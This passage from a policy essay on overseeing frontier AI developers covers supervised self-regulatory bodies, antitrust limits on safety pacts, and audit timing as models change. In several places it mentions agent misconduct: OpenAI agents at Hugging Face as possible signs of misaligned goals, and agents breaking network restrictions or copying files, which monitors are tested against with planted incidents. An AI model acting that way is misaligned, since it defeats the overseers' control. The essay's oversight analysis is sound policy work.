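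Cato would split oversight of AI developers among several private bodies, each supervised by a government agency with expertise in its subject. A cybersecurity body might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and a biology body to the health department. CAISI would set minimum standards for all of them. The private bodies could write and run tests, but only a government agency could fine a developer or stop a release.

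Keeping the power to punish in government is sensible, and it would avoid most of the legal problems in *Alpine*. Splitting the testing among several bodies is less attractive. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face were both a cybersecurity problem and possible evidence of misaligned goals, and no existing agency covers misaligned goals. The bodies would also compete for the few hundred people who can do this work, and Cato acknowledges that developers would look for the most lenient body.

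### Why safety agreements can break antitrust law

A shared safety rule is also an agreement among competitors, and the Sherman Act forbids such agreements if they unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

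Similar public statements aren't normally enough to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required facts that point to an actual agreement, so the subscribers will probably need more than speeches and essays. But if a standards body told its members not to train a larger model before March, future plaintiffs would have written evidence of an agreement.

Good intentions would be a poor defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger, and AI developers make a similar argument about their race. Agreeing on how to test for biological weapons risks is much safer legally than agreeing to slow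 down, because companies that share a test can still compete to build the best model that passes it.

Brokers have more protection from antitrust law because the government supervises them. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let exchanges fix brokers' commissions, which would normally clearly violate antitrust law, because Congress had given the SEC power over those rates. An AI body would need a comparable law to get the same protection. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that safety work does not need to wait for one.

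Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, November 2026). Their caution is understandable, since an exemption written for safety could also shelter deals on prices or product launches. But guidance on what the government's lawyers will tolerate doesn't stop private customers from suing, as the subscribers did in September. A narrow exemption would cover only the safety rules that a supervisor had approved and leave everything else open to challenge.

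### What disappears with the supervisor

On 29 September President Trump announced a voluntary agreement with AI executives. It included independent audits and protections against AI agents entering systems without permission, and Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump said the companies would be "policing each other". Trump also called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*. The agreement leaves room to turn its measures into law later.

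The table compares FINRA with Thomas's design and with the Standards Authority as its founders planned it in September.

| | FINRA | Thomas's body | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to join | Every brokerage firm that deals with the public | Every American developer above the threshold | Nobody |
| Who in government approves the rules | SEC | New supervisor in the Commerce Department | Nobody |
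| If the body is too lenient | SEC can change the rules and prosecute | Supervisor can write rules and punish developers | Other laws may apply, but nobody can correct the body |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Extra tests and monitoring; supervisor handles the heaviest | Not set out |
| Protection from antitrust suits | Where the SEC supervises | Congress would have to grant it | None of its own |

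The Authority could still help developers agree on how to report incidents and what counts as passing a test. They have no common standards for either, and they can set them faster than Congress can. The Authority could also accredit auditors, which is urgent because the White House wants developers to hire some by 31 December.

But a broker that leaves FINRA loses its business, whereas a developer that leaves the Authority would lose only its membership and some goodwill. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because its rivals hadn't made the same promise. A joint pledge would remove that excuse only as long as every important rival took part, and xAI and the leading Chinese developers aren't among the founders.

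In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, a blog post for the left-leaning Roosevelt Institute, Graham Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for SROs within a wider system of public regulation, but warns against rules that lock in benefits for a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the September agreement lets companies decide how much oversight they get. An earlier Brookings essay, *With AI we need both competition and safety*, called for enforceable standards that apply to every company, because otherwise some will cut corners and leave society to bear the damage. Much of this criticism applies to the Standards Authority but not to Thomas's supervised body.

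The government could restore some supervision without waiting for Congress. Thomas suggests that the president sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that can protect such agreements from antitrust suits. The Trump administration used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The developers' body would submit its testing rules to CAISI for approval. Developers could refuse to take part, but federal agencies would buy AI only from companies that followed the rules.

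## Keeping oversight current as models change

AI models may change before anyone has applied the rules for testing them, no matter who writes those rules. Whether oversight keeps up depends on how long a finding stays true, how long a check takes, and how long a rule takes to write. Financial auditors can take months because a company's accounts for 2025 will still describe 2025 ten years later. A finding about an AI model, however, is useful mainly while people still use that model.

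Suppose an audit takes ten weeks and the developer releases a new model every eight. Auditors who start on release day will publish two weeks after the model's successor has come out, and the same will happen with every later model. If a check takes D weeks and new models arrive every T weeks, readers have an up-to-date report for a share of the time equal to

(T − D) / T,

or never, if D is larger than T. A two-week check would leave them covered for six weeks in eight.

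### Anthropic's releases in 2026

Anthropic's releases come close to this example. Claude Fable 5 was out by 12 June, when the Commerce Department made the company withdraw it. Fable 5.1 followed, and Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Those two successors came within 150 days, or one every 75 days on average. If each audit took ten weeks (70 days), readers would have a current report for about five days out of every 75.

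The gaps between releases are shorter across the whole company. Claude Opus 5.5 was out by 22 September, and Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* lists an evaluation of Claude Sonnet 5.5 six days later. Auditors who started on Opus 5.5 on 22 September would have finished on 1 December, three weeks after Fable 5.2 came out. Their report would still have some value, since Anthropic was recommending Opus 5.5 for most coding and office work, but it wouldn't cover the company's most capable model.

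Quicker checks exist, but they answer narrower questions. In its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5*, METR (2026) describes testing the model on five tasks over ten business days before release. The tests were meant to establish whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research. METR did not check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds or whether the model had particular alignment properties. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's deeper investigation of the same question took several months.

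### How fast the models are changing

How much a late report matters depends on how different the next model is. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), one of the best recent measures, tests how well a model chooses experiments. The model proposes experiments on one of eight AI research tasks and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent does the programming and stays the same in every run. The paper compares the models with 24 human experts who worked under the same conditions, using the best expert attempt at each task as the baseline.

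Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results, regardless of the computing time they used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

These two trends have very different consequences for an auditor. Over a ten-week audit, or about 2.3 months, the best available efficiency would grow by a factor of

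2^(2.3/3) ≈ 1.7.

Measured by final results, the factor is only 2^(2.3/14.6), or about 1.12. An auditor therefore has to say which ability a finding depends on before anyone can estimate how long the finding will stay valid. The tasks were also deliberately easy to score and gave quick feedback, which much real research does not.

OpenAI's figures point to a sharper change. In November, Pachocki published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

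This doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. According to *gw's Shortform* (2026), OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research at once. If so, the rate should fall again when the backlog runs out. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices show no such break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which the loss figure doesn't capture.

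According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research. A comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) suggests that Anthropic may instead have got the same one-off boost that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's progress had doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length.

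In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). It attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. But on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

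*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) also finds that models are progressing more slowly on the companies' own work than on benchmarks. Extrapolations from benchmarks suggest that models can reliably complete tasks 33 times as long as those they complete inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those they complete inside Google.

I would not make a regulator's timetable depend on settling this dispute.

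A ten-week audit is too slow even if progress is steady, because new model versions keep arriving. Estimates of faster progress matter more for rules, which take years to write.

### Twelve years for one rule

The rule requiring listed companies to recover bonuses based on wrong accounts shows how long rulemaking can take. Congress ordered it in July 2010. The SEC proposed a text in 2015, asked for more comments in 2021 and 2022, and adopted the rule in October 2022. Companies then had until December 2023 to write their own policies. At one new version every 75 days, Anthropic would produce nearly 60 versions of a model between Congress's order and the SEC's adoption of the rule.

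Congress had set no deadline for that rule and had given the SEC dozens of others to write. It gave the SEC 270 days to write the rules for the whistleblower programme, which was part of the same law, and the SEC finished about five weeks late. But a deadline doesn't always work. The SEC also had 270 days to write a rule making oil and mining companies disclose their payments to governments. A court threw out the first version, Congress threw out the second, and the SEC adopted a third in December 2020.

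AI law has also been slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. An industry body like FINRA might write rules faster, but Thomas expects that without pressure it would write one acceptable set and then stop, which is why Thomas's design includes deadlines.

### Mortgage securities before 2008

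Finance also changes quickly, but auditors and regulators coped badly with the mortgage securities that led to the 2008 crisis. That failure weakens the argument that their methods can keep up with AI because they have handled new financial products before.

Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors slices of the payments. Holders of the senior slices collected first, so they would lose money only if a great many borrowers defaulted. Rating agencies gave those slices their top rating, AAA. Banks then pooled the riskier slices from many deals into new securities, called collateralised debt obligations, and the agencies rated most of those AAA too.

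The second step depended on the slices failing independently. Suppose a bank pools ten risky slices, each with a 5% chance of failing, and the senior investors lose money only if at least four fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is about 0.1%. If the slices always fail together, for example because they all depend on national house prices, the chance is 5%, about fifty times higher. The agencies relied heavily on data from years when house prices had mostly risen and from loans made under stricter standards.

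*The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by a commission Congress set up, found that the rating agency Moody's had rated nearly 19,000 securities backed by subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit) before it built a model specifically for them in late 2006. That year Moody's gave AAA ratings to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them. House prices had started to fall in 2006, but the rating agencies didn't begin mass downgrades until July 2007.

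The banks also paid for the ratings, and an agency that stopped work to build a better model would have lost business to its rivals. Some warning signs were easy to check. Clayton, a firm that banks hired to review samples of loans, found that 28% failed to meet the lenders' own standards. The banks accepted 39% of those anyway and left this out of the documents they gave investors.

Regulators were late too. The Federal Reserve had been able to restrict abusive mortgage lending since 1994, but it adopted broad rules only in July 2008, after the subprime market had collapsed. Many of the lenders weren't banks, so no federal examiner visited them regularly.

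### Findings that expire

The AAA ratings rested on an assumption about house prices, but they did not automatically lapse when that assumption failed. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion in an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when any of those conditions fails.

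An expiry condition would have suited METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report. The review called the risk low mainly because the models Anthropic had on 15 July were limited in capability. That reason will weaken with every new model, and Opus 5.5 appeared before the review did. The condition could have been that the finding held only while no model in use at Anthropic exceeded a given score on a given set of tests.

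The conditions and the timing of the next check would differ from claim to claim. A schedule might look like this:

| Finding | When it lapses | How to renew it |
|---|---|---|
| Test environments can't reach the internet | Any change to the network settings | Automatic test every hour |
| Monitors catch misbehaving agents | New model or new monitor | Planted incidents, before staff use the model widely |
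| The model can't help a novice build a biological weapon | New model, new tools or a newly discovered way of prompting it | Expert tests before internal use and again before release |
| The safety team can stop a launch | Change of policy, or departure of the person in charge | Interviews and records, yearly and after each change |

Such a scheme needs somebody with access to monitor the conditions, since a developer has little reason to announce that its clean report has lapsed. If the conditions are so strict that every small update suspends a finding, the developer will spend much of the year without a valid one, and customers and officials will learn to ignore the lapses. An auditor also can't write a condition for something nobody has thought of. The rating agencies might have listed falling house prices as a condition, but probably not every way lenders were loosening their standards.

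### Reviews after a release or an incident

Brundage and colleagues propose reserving deep periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and adding a review after each major release or serious incident. Yearly interviews about culture are cheap, and their findings don't go out of date with each new model. But they can miss a sudden change of leadership or priorities, so a new safety framework should prompt an early review.

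Reviews after a release or an incident focus effort where something has changed, but they make the auditors' workload uneven. If three developers release models in the same fortnight, the few qualified teams can't examine every model properly. A developer might also call a large change a minor update to avoid a review. An incident prompts a review only if somebody notices it, and Anthropic took seven months to find its fourth break-in.

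The biggest gap in oversight is models that only the company uses. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause protects the public from misuse, but if outside reviews started only at release, it would also delay them while Anthropic's staff kept using any new models they had. Amodei proposes that the law require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, which would close most of the gap.

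A developer produces many internal versions, though, and nobody could audit them all. Pretraining loss might help auditors choose which ones to examine. Pachocki suggests that companies agree on limits, based partly on loss, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A regulator could take the more modest step of requiring a new review whenever the loss falls a set amount below that of the last model reviewed.

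Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. That would give reviewers an early start. But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as writing code and solving problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in capability, so the regulator would also need a trigger based on capability tests. Each company would also have to measure its loss on the same hidden text, because a figure based on OpenAI's private code can't be compared with a rival's.

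### Automated monitoring

Software can repeat a simple check far more often than an auditor can. It could compare a model's digital fingerprint with that of the version auditors tested, or send the same questions to the public service every day and check whether the answers change. Brundage and colleagues would use such checks to monitor the fastest changes, including unplanned ones in a system's settings.

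Each check takes few resources, but the alarms take time to investigate. If a developer runs 1,000 checks an hour and one in 1,000 gives a false alarm, staff must investigate 24 false alarms a day. The software also needs permanent access to sensitive systems, which gives hackers another way in. A changed fingerprint shows only that the model is different, so somebody still has to find out whether it is more dangerous. That job is getting harder, at least for the abilities that matter to AI research, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

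### Rules that set an outcome

A rule lasts longer if it states a result and leaves the method to the developer. A requirement to use a particular monitoring program could be obsolete within months, while a requirement to catch at least 95% of planted incidents within a day could stay in force as both the models and the monitors changed. By the formula used earlier for clean test results, a developer that caught each of 60 realistic planted incidents within a day would show with about 95% confidence that it met the standard.

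The regulator has to pay for good tests and keep renewing them, because developers will learn what the planted incidents look like. An outcome standard also works poorly for rare disasters. An AAA rating was in effect a promise of a very low chance of loss, and investors didn't learn that many of the ratings were wrong until house prices fell. For the worst AI risks, a regulator would have to set standards for things it can observe sooner, such as how fast a company stops an agent that is copying files.

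### Waiting before using a new model

Unlike the remedies discussed so far, which try to make checks faster, a waiting period slows the developer down. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait, starting when training ends, before it uses any new model that "advances the frontier" for capabilities research.

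METR had fourteen days, ten of them working days, for its preliminary tests of Opus 5.5, which is far too little time for a ten-week audit. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, for models with significantly greater capabilities. A ten-week audit would fit into 90 days but not 60. Lifland estimates that applying a 60-to-90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

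The more useful the new model is, the more the developer loses by waiting. If the model would make research 20% faster, a 14-day wait loses the equivalent of 2.8 days' work at the old speed, and if it would double the speed, the wait loses 14 days' work. Companies will therefore be most tempted to shorten the wait when their models are speeding up research the most, which is a reason to require the wait by law.

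Anthropic's wait covers only research on capabilities. A new model could still do other work inside the company during those two weeks, and an agent that broke through its network restrictions on the first day would be just as dangerous. The company also decides for itself which models advance the frontier. A delay doesn't make anyone check the model, so a law should require an outside review to finish before the wait can end. Evaluators who already worked inside the company could begin on the first day, because they would know its systems and wouldn't have to negotiate for access.
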